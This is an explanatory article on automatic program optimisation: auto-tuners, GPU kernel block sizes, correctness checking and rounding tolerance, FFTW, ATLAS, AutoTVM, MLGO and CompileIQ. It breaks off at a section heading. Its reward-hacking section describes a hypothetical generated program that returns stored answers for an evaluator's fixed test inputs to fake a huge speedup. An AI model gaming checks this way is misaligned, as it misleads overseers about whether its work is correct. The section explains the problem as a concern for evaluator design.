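# Auto-tuning and reinforcement-learning systems that optimise their own programs

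## How a program can be optimised automatically, and what counts as correct

Automatic program optimisation is the use of software to find faster versions of programs. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, have long done part of this work by fixed rules. Other systems generate many versions of a program, run them on the target machine and keep the fastest. This search method first became common in numerical computing, where the fastest way to multiply two matrices differs from one processor to the next. It has since spread to compilers and to AI systems that write code, including the code used to train and run AI. A faster version is useful only if it still computes the right result, and checking this can be harder than finding the faster version.

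### The search loop

Auto-tuning is the simplest form of automatic program optimisation. *Tuning the Tuner* (Willemsen, van Nieuwpoort and van Werkhoven, 2025) describes it as an optimisation algorithm exploring a search space, a set of functionally equivalent variants of one program. If X is the search space and f(x) is the running time of variant x on a given machine with a given input, the tuner looks for the x in X with the smallest f(x). A new machine or input size can change which variant is fastest, and the search then has to be repeated.

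Most tuners work in a loop, which *Record-Remix-Replay* (2026) describes. They generate a candidate, run it, measure it, and use the measurement to choose the next one. Every system of this kind has the same few parts. The search space defines what the system can propose, and a proposer picks candidates from it. An evaluator runs each candidate, times it and, in most systems, checks its output. A rule then determines what to keep, which may be only the fastest correct candidate so far or a population of promising ones to change further.

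An evaluator can also estimate a program's performance instead of measuring it. *MLKAPS* (2025) distinguishes tuners that use a performance model to rank candidates from self-tuning libraries such as FFTW (for Fourier transforms) and ATLAS (for linear algebra), which time their candidates on the target machine. Timing takes longer than estimating but is more informative.

### A worked example: three block sizes

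Much of the current work concerns GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy computation on a graphics processor (GPU), with many threads running the same code in parallel. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few kernels, matrix multiplication above all, take up most of the running time of large language models. Memory makes kernels hard to write well. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) explains that a GPU has gigabytes of main memory, but a block of threads shares only 48 to 256 kilobytes of fast memory. A good kernel fetches each number from main memory as few times as possible.

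When an M×K matrix A is multiplied by a K×N matrix B, each entry of the product C is the dot product of a row of A and a column of B. A kernel that computes the entries one at a time reads 2K numbers for each. The kernel in *Matrix Multiplication*, a tutorial for Triton, an open-source language for writing GPU kernels, instead computes a block of C with m rows and n columns at once, moving along the K dimension in steps of length k. It reads K(m + n) numbers for mn entries, which is K(1/m + 1/n) per entry. Blocks of 2×2 therefore halve the reads, and blocks of 128×128 cut them by a factor of 128. *On Algorithmic Cache Optimization* (2023) works through the 2×2 case for 4×4 matrices.

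Larger blocks of data would always be better if fast memory were unlimited, but each step has to hold k(m + n) numbers there. With m = n = 256, k = 512 and two bytes per number, a step needs 512 kilobytes. A block of threads on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs has only 227 kilobytes, so the program could not run. On an ordinary processor it would still run, but slowly, because a block of data too large for the cache pushes out data that the program is about to need again (*Latency Based Tiling*, 2025).

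The best sizes therefore lie somewhere in the middle, and the practical way to find them is to try different ones. Chandran, Rinderer and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Aware Features for CUTLASS Kernel Selection*, built a search space from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of templates for matrix kernels. Their generator offers four values of m, nine of n and five of k, for 180 combinations. It also varies how far ahead the kernel loads its data, how blocks of threads are grouped, how the GPU schedules the work and how the input matrices are laid out in memory. The times below are based on one second to compile and run each setting, the round figure that Willemsen and colleagues use in their own illustration.

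| What the tuner varies | Settings | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| Three block sizes | 180 | 3 minutes |
| All choices, one memory layout | 534,600 | 6.2 days |
| All choices, four memory layouts | 2,138,400 | 24.8 days |
| The same, after removing invalid combinations | 242,971 | 2.8 days |

Those times are for one matrix size. Chandran and colleagues tested 17 sizes, which took 3.9 million measurements, or 45 days at the same rate.

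Tuners therefore rarely measure everything. *CLTune* (2017) tried 117 of 241,600 settings for matrix multiplication, comparing random picks with two guided methods, simulated annealing and particle swarm search. Simulated annealing moves from one setting to a neighbouring one and sometimes accepts a slower one to avoid getting stuck. Particle swarm search moves a group of trial settings towards the best found so far. Both guided methods beat random picks on every device. In the Triton tutorial, a person narrows the choice to 16 settings for NVIDIA GPUs, and the autotuner times all 16 whenever the matrix dimensions change.

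The gain from tuning depends heavily on the baseline, the program against which the speedup is measured. (A speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's, so 2× means half the time.) In measurements by Chandran and colleagues, the best valid kernel for a given matrix size was typically 1,070 times as fast as the worst, which nobody would use in practice. A kernel picked at random reached 28.5% of the best speed on average, and the best single setting for all sizes reached 71%, so the speedup was about 3.5× over the random pick and 1.4× over the single setting. Willemsen, Ringoot and Edelman (2026), in *Portable to Efficient*, report gains of 3× to 7× from tuning a linear algebra kernel, measured against the median setting in the search space, which is closer to a random pick than to an expert's choice.

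### Proposers that learn

Annealing starts from scratch each time, whereas reinforcement learning can train a proposer that learns from earlier attempts. In each state, the learner takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts it learns to maximise the total reward. The learned rule for choosing an action in each state is called the policy. When the task is to write a program, the state can be the instructions so far, an action can add one more instruction, and the reward can rise with correct outputs and fall with running time.

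Large language models can also generate candidate programs. They are trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection that includes source code, and can then write a new version of a program on request. Yu and colleagues see the search space as the main difference from auto-tuning. A tuner chooses among options that a person has laid out in advance, whereas a language model can propose any program it can write, including incorrect programs and algorithms nobody thought to list.

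The evaluator therefore has far more to do. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (Shui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest entry from Baidu in which the coding agents Codex and Claude Code wrote the kernels, while separate software enforced checks on compilation, correctness and timing. Kernels that the agents wrote with expert direction ran faster than those they wrote alone. Developers can also combine the two approaches by training a language model with reinforcement learning, using the evaluator's score as the reward.

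### Four senses of "its own program"

People use the phrase "a system that optimises its own program" for at least four different arrangements:

- A library tunes itself. FFTW, for instance, times several ways to compute a Fourier transform on the user's machine and adopts a fast one.
- A compiler learns its own decisions, so that a trained policy takes the place of rules that programmers wrote by hand.
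- An AI system speeds up the code that trains or runs it, as when AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models, improved a kernel for training that same family of models.
- An agent edits its own source code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

Optimisation feeds back into the optimiser only when an AI system speeds up its own training or running, or when an agent edits its own source. Tuning makes FFTW compute transforms faster but doesn't change its search procedure. Similarly, a compiler with a learned policy produces better programs, but the procedure that trained the policy stays the same. Faster training can bring forward the next version of the model that proposes the code, and an edit to an agent's source can change how the agent makes its next edit.

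The feedback can still be weak. If a kernel accounts for 5% of training time, reducing its runtime to zero would shorten training by only 5%.

### Specifications and ways to meet them

A program is correct only relative to a specification, which states what the program must do. For multiplying matrices A and B to get C, the specification could be the formula, in which entry (i, j) of C is the sum over all l of A(i, l) times B(l, j). It could also be a reference program, such as three nested loops that are slow but easy to trust, or a list of tests, such as a hundred pairs of matrices with their products. The tests define the right answer only for the inputs listed, whereas the formula and the reference program define it for every input, though any bugs in the reference program become part of the specification.

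When a reference program is available, the goal is to establish that the candidate is equivalent to it, meaning that both give the same output on every permitted input. Several methods can establish equivalence or at least provide evidence for it.

The approach that takes the least work is to make programs correct by construction. If every setting in a template's search space produces a program that computes the same function, candidates don't need individual checks. In CUTLASS, for example, changing the block sizes changes the order of the work but not the mathematical task. Triton's autotuner also relies on this approach, and its documentation describes timing each setting but doesn't mention comparing outputs. The guarantee depends on the template being correct, and a bug in it can affect many candidates at once.

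A proof covers every input because it is based on the code itself, and it works for candidates from any source. It needs a formal model of what each instruction does, and any mistake in that model weakens the proof.

An exhaustive test runs the program on every possible input, which can be practical when inputs are small. The *expf test* in LLVM, an open-source compiler project, checks a function that computes e to the power x for a 32-bit number x. It tests about 4.3 billion values, from minus infinity to infinity, in every rounding mode and compares the results with those of a high-precision library. A function that takes two such numbers would have about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them at a billion a second would take 585 years.

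The remaining check, the sampled test, is by far the most common for kernels. The Triton tutorial runs its matrix kernel on one pair of random 512×512 matrices and compares the result with PyTorch's. This is reasonable for a tutorial, but it can miss errors. The kernel contains special code for matrices whose sides are not multiples of the block sizes, and the test would pass without that code because 512 is a multiple of every block size on the tutorial's list. Data races make parallel programs harder still to test, as Driscoll and colleagues stress. In a data race, two threads access the same memory in an unpredictable order, which may cause errors only in very rare runs, so a kernel can pass on one input and later fail on the same input.

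### What a checker can decide

Not every optimisation can be proved correct, because no method can decide equivalence for programs in general. Suppose that, for any program P, one new program runs P and then prints 0, and another prints 0 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when P finishes. A method that could always decide equivalence could therefore also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

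Kappé (2025), in *On Propositional Program Equivalence (extended abstract)*, gives two ways around the obstacle: restrict the programs, or use another notion of equivalence. Restricting the programs is often practical in optimisation, because the fragments worth optimising are often short. *Tamarin* (2018) considers machine code that reads two registers and runs for a fixed number of steps. Both the number of inputs and the length of each run are finite, so one could in principle check equivalence by testing every input. The step limit matters if the code has loops, because two programs can agree for the first ten steps and differ later, when a counter reaches 42. Code without loops always finishes, so a high enough limit lets the test establish full equivalence.

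In practice, solvers often use bit-blasting instead of trying every input. *Bounded Model Checking of RISC-V Machine Code* (2025) describes this technique, which translates arithmetic on fixed-width words into one large formula whose variables are single bits. The formula expresses the claim that some input makes the two programs differ. If the solver shows that no assignment of bits satisfies it, the programs are equivalent. A machine can always answer the question in principle, but doing so can still take too long.

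### Rounding and tolerance

Numerical code has a problem of its own, which is that the optimised program usually does give a different output. Computers store most fractional and very large numbers inexactly. The single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits, and between 2^26 (about 67 million) and 2^27 (about 134 million) this is enough for only every eighth whole number. It can represent 100,000,000 but not 100,000,001, which rounds back to 100,000,000. Hence:

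(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so adding the same terms in a different order can change the result. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that this happens because every addition rounds, by an amount that depends on the sizes of the numbers.

A tuner of matrix kernels changes the order in which numbers are added. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists block sizes among the choices that can alter this order, along with the number of pieces into which a kernel splits a long sum. The variants in such a search space are therefore equivalent in exact arithmetic but often give different results on the machine. Driscoll and colleagues say that optimised kernels almost never match their reference bit for bit.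 A few kernels even give different results from one run to the next on the same input, because their threads add partial results in whatever order they finish.

An evaluator for numerical code therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference from the reference output that it accepts. The Triton test allows 0.01. An evaluator rejects good kernels for harmless rounding if its tolerance is too small, and accepts real mistakes if it is too large. For example, if a kernel's correct outputs all lie between −0.01 and 0.01, a candidate that returned only zeros would pass the Triton test. Driscoll and colleagues give a subtler case, in which a candidate leaves out a step that clips extreme values. The omission may look acceptable on test inputs without extreme values, but it makes the model that uses the kernel less accurate.

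Proving that two programs are equal over the real numbers removes the need for a tolerance when comparing them, but it does not limit the rounding error. Integer arithmetic is exact within its fixed width, so an evaluator can require identical output from code that sorts integers or uses them for cryptography.

### Reward hacking

A program can score well on a measure meant to stand in for correctness and speed without being correct or fast. Reward hacking means gaining a high score in a way that the score's designer did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward, which is what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, which is what the system optimises. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

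In a hypothetical example, an evaluator for matrix multiplication tests every candidate program on the same three pairs of matrices and scores it by its speedup, provided that all three products are correct. One candidate contains no multiplication and instead returns stored answers for those three pairs and zeros for any other input. The evaluator records an enormous speedup and no errors.

Using fresh random matrices on every run would defeat this trick, but it may not repair the proxy completely. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. An exploit can be possible in principle without a given search ever finding it, and much depends on what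 the search space contains. A tuner that only chooses block sizes cannot return a table of stored answers, while a language model can write one in a few lines.

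## A Fourier transform library that tunes itself: FFTW

FFTW is a free C library that computes Fourier transforms and adapts itself to the machine it runs on. Matteo Frigo and Steven G. Johnson developed it at MIT and first described it in 1997. Its search for the fastest program is very safe because every candidate is correct by construction, which lets FFTW choose among them by speed alone.

### Splitting a transform into smaller ones

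A discrete Fourier transform turns a list of n numbers, such as samples of a sound, into n numbers that give the strength and phase of each frequency. For an input X, output number k is

Y[k] = Σ_j X[j] · w_n^(jk)

where j runs from 0 to n − 1 and w_n is the complex number e^(−2πi/n), whose n-th power is 1. Following this formula directly takes n² multiplications, which is over a million for n = 1024.

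Most libraries use some variant of the Cooley–Tukey algorithm instead. It takes only two or three lines of algebra to derive, as Johnson and Frigo (2008) point out in *Implementing FFTs in Practice*. Suppose n = p × q. Write each input position as j = qa + b and each output position as k = c + pd, where a and c run from 0 to p − 1, and b and d from 0 to q − 1. The product jk then has four terms: qac, pqad, bc and pbd. The term pqad is a multiple of n, so it only contributes a factor of 1. Since w_n^q = w_p and w_n^p = w_q, this leaves

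Y[c + pd] = Σ_b w_q^(bd) · w_n^(bc) · ( Σ_a w_p^(ac) · X[qa + b] )

The inner sum is a transform of size p, computed once for each of the q values of b. The program multiplies the results by the constants w_n^(bc), called "twiddle factors", and then computes p transforms of size q.

With n = 4 and the input (s, t, u, v), the inner transforms give s + u, s − u, t + v and t − v. The only twiddle factor other than 1 is −i, which multiplies t − v. The four outputs are (s + u) + (t + v), (s − u) − i(t − v), (s + u) − (t + v) and (s − u) + i(t − v). This method takes 8 additions or subtractions, compared with 12 for the direct formula.

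The saving grows with size. Splitting a transform of size 1024 into 32 × 32 gives 64 transforms of size 32. Computing each of these by the direct formula takes 66,560 multiplications in all, including the twiddle factors, about a sixteenth of the number needed without splitting. The program can also split the smaller transforms again.

### Codelets, plans and wisdom

For small sizes, FFTW has ready-made blocks of straight-line C code called codelets. The version that Frigo and Johnson presented in their 1998 conference paper, *FFTW*, had one for every size up to 16 and for 32 and 64. The size-64 codelet is about 2,400 lines long, with 912 additions and 248 multiplications, according to *A Fast Fourier Transform Compiler* (Frigo, 1999).

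A separate program, genfft, generates the codelets. It starts from a textbook algorithm in symbolic form and simplifies it with local rules, such as replacing a + 0 with a. It then orders the operations so that intermediate results can stay in the processor's registers, and prints C code. One less obvious rule makes all constants positive and moves the minus signs into neighbouring additions. This typically made codelets 10–15% faster, because the processor loads each constant from memory and no longer needs both 0.5 and −0.5. For a transform of size 13, the simplifier cut a published algorithm from 214 additions and 76 multiplications to 176 and 68.

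A plan specifies how to split a transform and which codelets to use. One plan for size 128 splits it into four transforms of size 32, splits each of those into eight of size 4, and computes the size-4 transforms with a codelet. The planner times many plans on the user's machine and keeps the fastest. A program that needs thousands of transforms of one size only has to plan once. It can also save the results, which FFTW calls "wisdom", to a file and load them next time.

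### The search for size 1024

In early versions, the planner chose only the sequence of sizes to split off, according to LibreTexts' *Adaptive Composition of FFT Algorithms*. A size of 1024 is ten 2s multiplied together. The factors can be separated or kept together at each of the nine gaps between them, which gives 2^9 = 512 ordered sequences, from a single 1024 to ten separate 2s. Because no codelet is larger than 64, only 492 of these are possible.

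The planner uses dynamic programming to avoid timing every plan. It solves the small cases first and reuses the answers. Suppose it has already found that the best plan for 128 is 8 × 16. When it splits an 8 off 1024, it reuses that plan for the remaining 128 and times only 8 × (8 × 16). Size 2 then has one option, size 4 has two (4 directly, or 2 × 2), size 8 has three, and so on up to ten for size 1024. The total is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, or 45 with the limit on codelets. For a transform of size 2^20, the same method cuts 524,288 options to 210.

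This saving depends on the assumption that the best plan for a given size is still the best when that transform is part of a larger one. Frigo and Johnson call this "in principle false", because the cache is then in a different state. A size-32 transform timed on its own may find its data in the cache, while the same transform inside a larger one may have to fetch it from main memory. They tried the search with and without the assumption and report good results with it, but give no figures.

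FFTW3, the 2003 rewrite, partly deals with this problem. As Frigo and Johnson explain in *The Design and Implementation of FFTW3*, the planner describes each subproblem by its memory layout as well as its size, so it can choose different plans for data stored side by side and data spread out in memory. The description still leaves out the cache's contents, and the search can still miss the fastest plan.

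The planner chooses different plans on different machines. For a transform of size 1024, the early planner chose the factorisation 8 × 8 × 16 on a Sun UltraSPARC and 32 × 32 on a Digital Alpha. FFTW3 has many more options, including the order of loops and whether to copy data before transforming it. The copying plans were meant for transforms that overwrite their input, but they also sped up other large transforms, often by 20% or more. Frigo and Johnson say that FFTW has a planner because they cannot predict what it will choose.

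### What the tuning gained

The most direct evidence that timing plans helps comes from comparing FFTW3's own planning modes. In "estimate" mode, the planner runs no candidate plans and picks the one with the fewest arithmetic operations and extra memory accesses. On a 2 GHz PowerPC G5, the speed of these plans was 20% lower than that of fully tuned plans at the median and 72% lower at worst. A quicker search, which often takes a tenth of the full planning time, lost at most 11% of the speed on the same transforms but 47% on a two-dimensional transform of size 1024 × 1024.

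In the 1998 paper, operation counts already looked like an unreliable guide to speed. For a transform of size 32,768, the plans differed by only a few percent in their number of operations but widely in speed, and the fastest plan did not have the fewest operations.

The original papers also compared FFTW with libraries that hardware vendors had tuned for their own machines. These results are now history:

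| Machine | Baseline | Result for FFTW |
|---|---|---|
| Sun UltraSPARC-I, 167 MHz | Sun Performance Library, double precision | Slower for sizes 128 to 2,048, faster for large sizes |
| Sun UltraSPARC-I, 167 MHz | Sun Performance Library, single precision | Faster at all sizes |
| IBM RS/6000 | IBM's ESSL | 55% faster at size 64, 12% slower at 16,384, 7% faster at 131,072 |
| Digital Alpha | Digital's DXML, size 64 only | About twice as fast |

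The smaller differences in this table mean little. In *The Fastest Fourier Transform in the West*, Frigo and Johnson (1997) report that repeated runs usually agreed to within 5%, but that shifting the data in memory could change a result by up to 10%. On one Pentium Pro, adding one line of code to FFTW slowed an unrelated library almost twentyfold, and they withheld all data from that machine.

The choice of libraries to compare with FFTW also drew criticism. Bernstein's *The art of FFT benchmarking* calls the comparisons "highly deceptive" because the original ones included no library optimised for the Pentium, where he says FFTW was never competitive. Bernstein wrote a competing library, djbfft, so he was not neutral, but such an omission would matter whoever pointed it out. By 2005 the FFTW developers claimed that it was generally faster than other public code and comparable with vendors'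 libraries.

### ATLAS and the tuners that followed

ATLAS (Automatically Tuned Linear Algebra Software) applied the same idea to matrices. Clint Whaley and Jack Dongarra developed it at the University of Tennessee in the late 1990s. During installation, ATLAS generates versions of a small matrix multiplication routine with different block sizes and loop structures, times them, and builds much of the rest of the library on the fastest. FFTW instead tunes when a program requests a particular transform, because knowing the best way to split one size is little help in splitting another.

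Both libraries search a space that their developers designed for one kind of computation. OpenTuner, which Jason Ansel and colleagues at MIT released in 2014, is a general framework. The user describes a program's adjustable parameters and supplies a way to measure its performance. OpenTuner then runs several search methods side by side and gives more trials to those that have been finding improvements. It still has to measure each candidate.

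AutoTVM, a 2018 addition to the TVM compiler for neural networks, replaced many of those measurements with a learned cost model, which predicts a candidate's speed from features of its code. AutoTVM times a batch of candidates and fits the model to the results. It then uses simulated annealing to search a much larger set for candidates with high predicted speed, times the most promising on the real machine, and fits the model again. The model only has to rank candidates well enough to find good ones to time. A bad model can waste trials or miss a fast program, but AutoTVM still bases its final choice on real measurements.

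AutoTVM needs a person to write a template for each kind of operation. Ansor, published in 2020 and also built on TVM, removed that requirement. It derives possible loop structures from the operation's mathematical definition, fills in details such as block sizes at random, and improves the results by evolutionary search guided by a learned cost model. Ansor can therefore find programs that a template's writer may not have thought of, but its correctness depends on a larger set of rewriting rules.

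Triton's autotuner is much simpler. It times only the settings the programmer lists, and the programmer can supply a performance model to shorten that list first.

### Why correctness is almost free, and what can still go wrong

The Cooley–Tukey identity holds for every input and every way of writing n as p × q, so if the smaller transforms are correct, the larger one is too. Applying the same argument repeatedly proves that all 512 ways of splitting 1024 are correct. Prime sizes, which cannot be split this way, use other algorithms with their own derivations.

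In its saved wisdom, FFTW3 stores a 128-bit fingerprint of each problem and a pointer to the part of the planner that solved it. If two problems happened to share a fingerprint, the answer should still be correct, because that part of the planner would either build a valid plan for the new problem or fail, and after a failure the search would continue as usual.

The C code can still implement the algebra incorrectly. Frigo found correctness "surprisingly easy" to achieve in genfft, because the simplification rules are easy to check and the rare bugs made the output completely wrong, but this describes only the bugs he noticed. The code around the codelets can also fail. FFTW's list of known bugs includes incorrect results from version 1.2's transforms for several computers working together, and a test program in version 1.2.1 that fails for sizes above 46,340. The likely cause of the second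 bug is an overflow in the test program, since 46,340 is the largest whole number whose square fits in a signed 32-bit integer.

Different plans can also give slightly different answers because of rounding. If two plans are almost equally fast, timing noise can affect which one FFTW picks, so the same program may produce different last digits on two runs. Reusing a saved plan avoids this, as does estimate mode, which takes no timings.

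A saved plan can be slow on a different processor, though. Frigo and Johnson took the best plans from a PowerPC G5 and ran them on a Pentium IV, and vice versa. In both directions, at least a third of the transforms lost 20% or more of their speed, with maximum losses of 40% on the G5 and 34% on the Pentium. The results are still correct, so only a new timing would reveal the slowdown.

### Testing a transform by its algebraic properties

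The obvious way to test a fast transform is to compare it with a slow one. FFTW's developers instead check three properties that any correct transform must have:

- **Linearity.** Transforming a sum of two inputs gives the sum of their transforms, and multiplying an input by a constant multiplies its transform by the same constant.
- **Impulse response.** If the input is 1 at position 0 and 0 everywhere else, every output is 1.
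- **Shift.** Moving every input number one place along, with the last one wrapping round to the front, multiplies output k by w_n^k.

Only the Fourier transform satisfies all three properties, so they specify it completely without a reference program. Any input is a sum of shifted impulses, each multiplied by a constant. The impulse and shift properties determine the output for each shifted impulse, and linearity then determines the output for any weighted sum of them.

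FFTW's test program cannot check every possible input, so it tests a sample. Debian's *verify-dft.c* runs 20 rounds by default and accepts errors up to a tolerance. FFTW's test notes describe an option that keeps testing random sizes and dimensions until the user stops it. The method comes from a 1995 paper by Funda Ergün. Donadio (2003) recommended it in *testing FFTs*, a newsgroup discussion, because many plausible-looking tests miss subtle errors.

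Sampling works better here than it does for most programs. Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof*, give tests for linear functions whose number of trials does not depend on the number of possible inputs. Such tests can miss a program that is wrong on only a few inputs, but a codelet is unlikely to fail this way because it performs the same additions and multiplications by constants whatever the data. A wrong constant therefore normally changes the output for almost every input. The tests are most likely to miss errors too small to exceed the tolerance and errors in sizes or memory layouts that nobody tested.

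## Learned decisions inside a compiler: MLGO

FFTW's plans are all correct because one identity covers every way of splitting a transform. No single identity covers the arbitrary programs a compiler must handle, so a compiler uses a set of rewrites that each preserve what a program computes. Much of its optimisation work is choosing where to apply them. In LLVM, engineers wrote the rules for these choices by hand and adjusted them for years. MLGO (Machine Learning Guided Optimization), which Google began adding to LLVM around 2020, replaces two of those rules with neural networks.

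### Two decisions that compilers make by rule

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. This removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copy, for instance when one of the arguments is a constant. The copy takes up space, but if the function has no other callers, the compiler can delete the original, and the program may shrink.

Each inlining decision affects later ones. *MLGO* (Qian and Trofin, 2022) gives the example of a function foo that calls bar, which calls baz. Inlining both calls leaves one short function, a saving that depends on both decisions. Finding the best set of decisions for a whole program is NP-hard, so compilers use rules of thumb. LLVM's rule estimates the cost of the copied code after simplification and compares it with a threshold that depends on factors such as how often the call runs. The rule is 2,115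 lines of code, according to *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026).

Register allocation decides which values to keep in registers, the small set of storage slots inside the processor. A value's live range is the stretch of the program during which the value is still needed. When a new live range needs a register and none is free, the compiler can evict another one, which means storing its value in memory and loading it back later. Evicting a value that a busy loop uses can slow the program far more than evicting one that the program needs only once.

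### Features, actions and rewards

Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, began with inlining for size, because file size is easy to measure and does not vary from run to run. At each call, the compiler feeds 11 numbers to a small neural network:

- for both the calling and the called function, the number of basic blocks (stretches of code without branches), the number of blocks that run only under some condition, and the number of places that use the function
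- for the call itself, its position in the graph of calls, the number of constant arguments and LLVM's estimate of the cost of inlining
- for the module being compiled, the number of functions and the number of calls between them

The output is 1 for "inline" or 0 for "don't". Ideally, the reward for inlining would be the number of bytes saved:

r = size of caller before − size of caller after + size of called function, if deleted

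Suppose inlining a 40-byte function makes its caller grow from 100 to 125 bytes. If the compiler can then delete the original, the reward is 100 − 125 + 40 = 15. If another caller still uses the original, the reward is −25.

The compiler does not know these sizes when it decides whether to inline a call, because it generates machine code only later. Trofin and colleagues therefore used the total size reduction for the finished module as the reward. All the inlining decisions in a module then share one reward, which makes learning slower.

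### Two ways to train the policy

Nobody knows the right decision for each call, so there are no correct labels to train the network on. Its developers first trained it to imitate LLVM's own rule, which gave it a reasonable starting point, and then improved it by trial and error.

One training method was policy gradient. During training, the policy π gives a probability for each action and picks at random accordingly. After compiling a module, the trainer changes the network's weights θ as follows, averaging over many compilations:

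θ ← θ + α · (R − B) · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

Here R is the total size reduction, B is the reduction that LLVM's rule achieves on the same module, α is the step size, and a_t is the action taken in state s_t. If the policy beats LLVM's rule, the update makes all the decisions from that compilation more likely, including any bad ones. Over many compilations, decisions that usually help should become more likely than those that don't. Trofin and colleagues used PPO, a refinement of this method.

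Evolution strategies work without a record of individual decisions. The trainer makes n copies of the network, adds random noise ε_i to the weights of each, and compiles with all of them. It then moves the weights towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + (α / nσ) · Σ_i F(θ + σε_i) · ε_i

where F is the total size reduction and σ sets the amount of noise. This is simpler to build but needs far more computing. The table gives results on a Google search application with over 28,000 modules, which was also the training software. The baseline is LLVM's -Oz setting, which aims for the smallest code.

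| Method | Hidden layers | Size reduction | Parallel workers × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 2 | 4.95% | 100 × 12 |
| Evolution strategies | 2 | 3.74% | 488 × 60 |
| Evolution strategies | 4 | 5.94% | 488 × 150 |

With the same network, evolution strategies used about 24 times as much computation and saved less. The best result came from a deeper network that also trained for longer, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from depth and how much from training time.

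The network is trained before Google ships the compiler, and its weights are then fixed, so the same source code always gives the same output. Running the network adds about 1% to compile time.

### Other programs, later versions and speed

To be useful in a general compiler, a policy must work on more than its training software. Qian and Trofin report size reductions of 3% to 7% across different software, and 6.3% for C++ code in Fuchsia, a Google operating system. When Trofin and colleagues repeated their measurements four months later, with newer versions of the programs and LLVM, the savings were somewhat smaller.

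Chen and colleagues report that the network Google was using by then, which was about two years old, still made more than ten production programs 8.52% smaller on average. Google had trained it differently from the 2021 networks, so this figure does not mean that the savings grew with age. Chen and colleagues also had a language model evolve an inlining rule in ordinary C++. The 143-line rule saved 8.79%, so gains of this size do not seem to require a neural network.

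Speed is harder to optimise because benchmarks are slow to run and their results are noisy. Trofin, in *ML Guided Optimizations (‘MLGO’)*, calls finding a reward for it "the main challenge". For register allocation, the reward is instead based on how far the policy reduces the extra loads and stores that evictions cause. The policy also picks which live range to evict, rather than making a yes-or-no choice. Qian and Trofin report that Google's large datacentre applications handled 0.3% to 1.5% more queries per second, and that the gain lasted for months. Trofin notes that Google values even a 0.5% gain because it means less hardware and power. MLGO's own developers reported these figures, mostly for internal software that outsiders cannot recompile, although Google has published a demonstration that trains on public code.

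### Correctness inherited from the compiler

MLGO's policy network makes only optimisation decisions and never edits code. LLVM's *Machine Learning* guide describes separating these decisions from those that preserve correctness. LLVM's *MLInlineAdvisor.cpp* shows the order of the steps for inlining. The compiler first rules out calls that a programmer has marked "never inline", calls from a function to itself and calls that it cannot legally inline. It uses the network only for the remaining calls, where the program is correct whether or not the call is inlined. If the network's output is to inline, LLVM's existing code does the copying.

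Even if the network's weights are random, the compiler should therefore produce correct programs, though they might be very large. As a precaution, LLVM stops optional inlining in a module once the module's estimated size has doubled. Chen and colleagues say the compiler's output is "always correct" for any policy that fits into this framework, which is true only if the rest of the compiler is correct and the source program has a well-defined meaning.

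The rest of LLVM has bugs of its own, and people have mostly used it with the hand-written rules. A policy that inlines in unusual places can pass functions of unusual size and shape to later stages of the compiler, which might trigger a bug that had affected no one for years. Google puts the compiler with its learned policy through the usual release process, and engineers can switch a module that causes trouble back to the hand-written rule.

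If source code has undefined behaviour, inlining can change the program's output even when the compiler follows the language standard. Suppose a C function next(x) returns x + 1 for a signed 32-bit integer, and its caller tests whether next(x) > x. If x is 2,147,483,647, the largest such integer, the addition overflows. Without inlining, the result typically wraps round to a negative number, and the test fails. After inlining, the compiler may replace x + 1 > x with "true", because the C standard places no requirements on a program whose signed arithmetic overflows. The standard allows both outputs, so checking that inlining is legal does not prevent the change. A program that has worked for years only because a call was not inlined could break when a new policy inlines it.

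### CompileIQ: tuning the compiler for one kernel

MLGO's developers wanted one policy that would work for many programs. They rejected automatically tuning the existing rules' parameters because values that work well for one program often work poorly for another. CompileIQ, which NVIDIA released in May 2026, tunes such parameters for one workload at a time.

CompileIQ searches over internal settings of NVIDIA's GPU compilers that have no public flags, such as strategies for allocating registers and ordering instructions. It starts with a population of configurations, compiles and times the user's kernel with each, keeps the best, and produces new ones by mutating and combining old ones. NVIDIA's example uses 20 generations with a population of 32. CompileIQ can tune these compiler settings together with the kernel's own settings, such as block sizes, which are what Triton's autotuner varies.

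NVIDIA reports gains of up to 15% at Meta on kernels from TritonBench and Helion. The figure appears in an AI-generated summary of the company's announcement, which attributes it to a conference talk and gives no baseline. NVIDIA's *CompileIQ Documentation* reports gains of 2% to 3% in some cases for highly optimised workloads.

NVIDIA recommends testing, even though the search chooses among settings of an existing compiler and one might expect correctness to carry over as it does in MLGO. In *Tuning NVCC for your CUDA kernel*, NVIDIA's example evaluator checks the kernel's output and gives any failure an invalid score. In *Booster Packs*, a guide to ready-made settings, NVIDIA tells users to compare results with a known-good reference. It also advises treating each settings file as specific to one kernel and one environment. These precautions suggest that NVIDIA does not assume every combination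 of settings is safe.

### A language model in place of the compiler's back end

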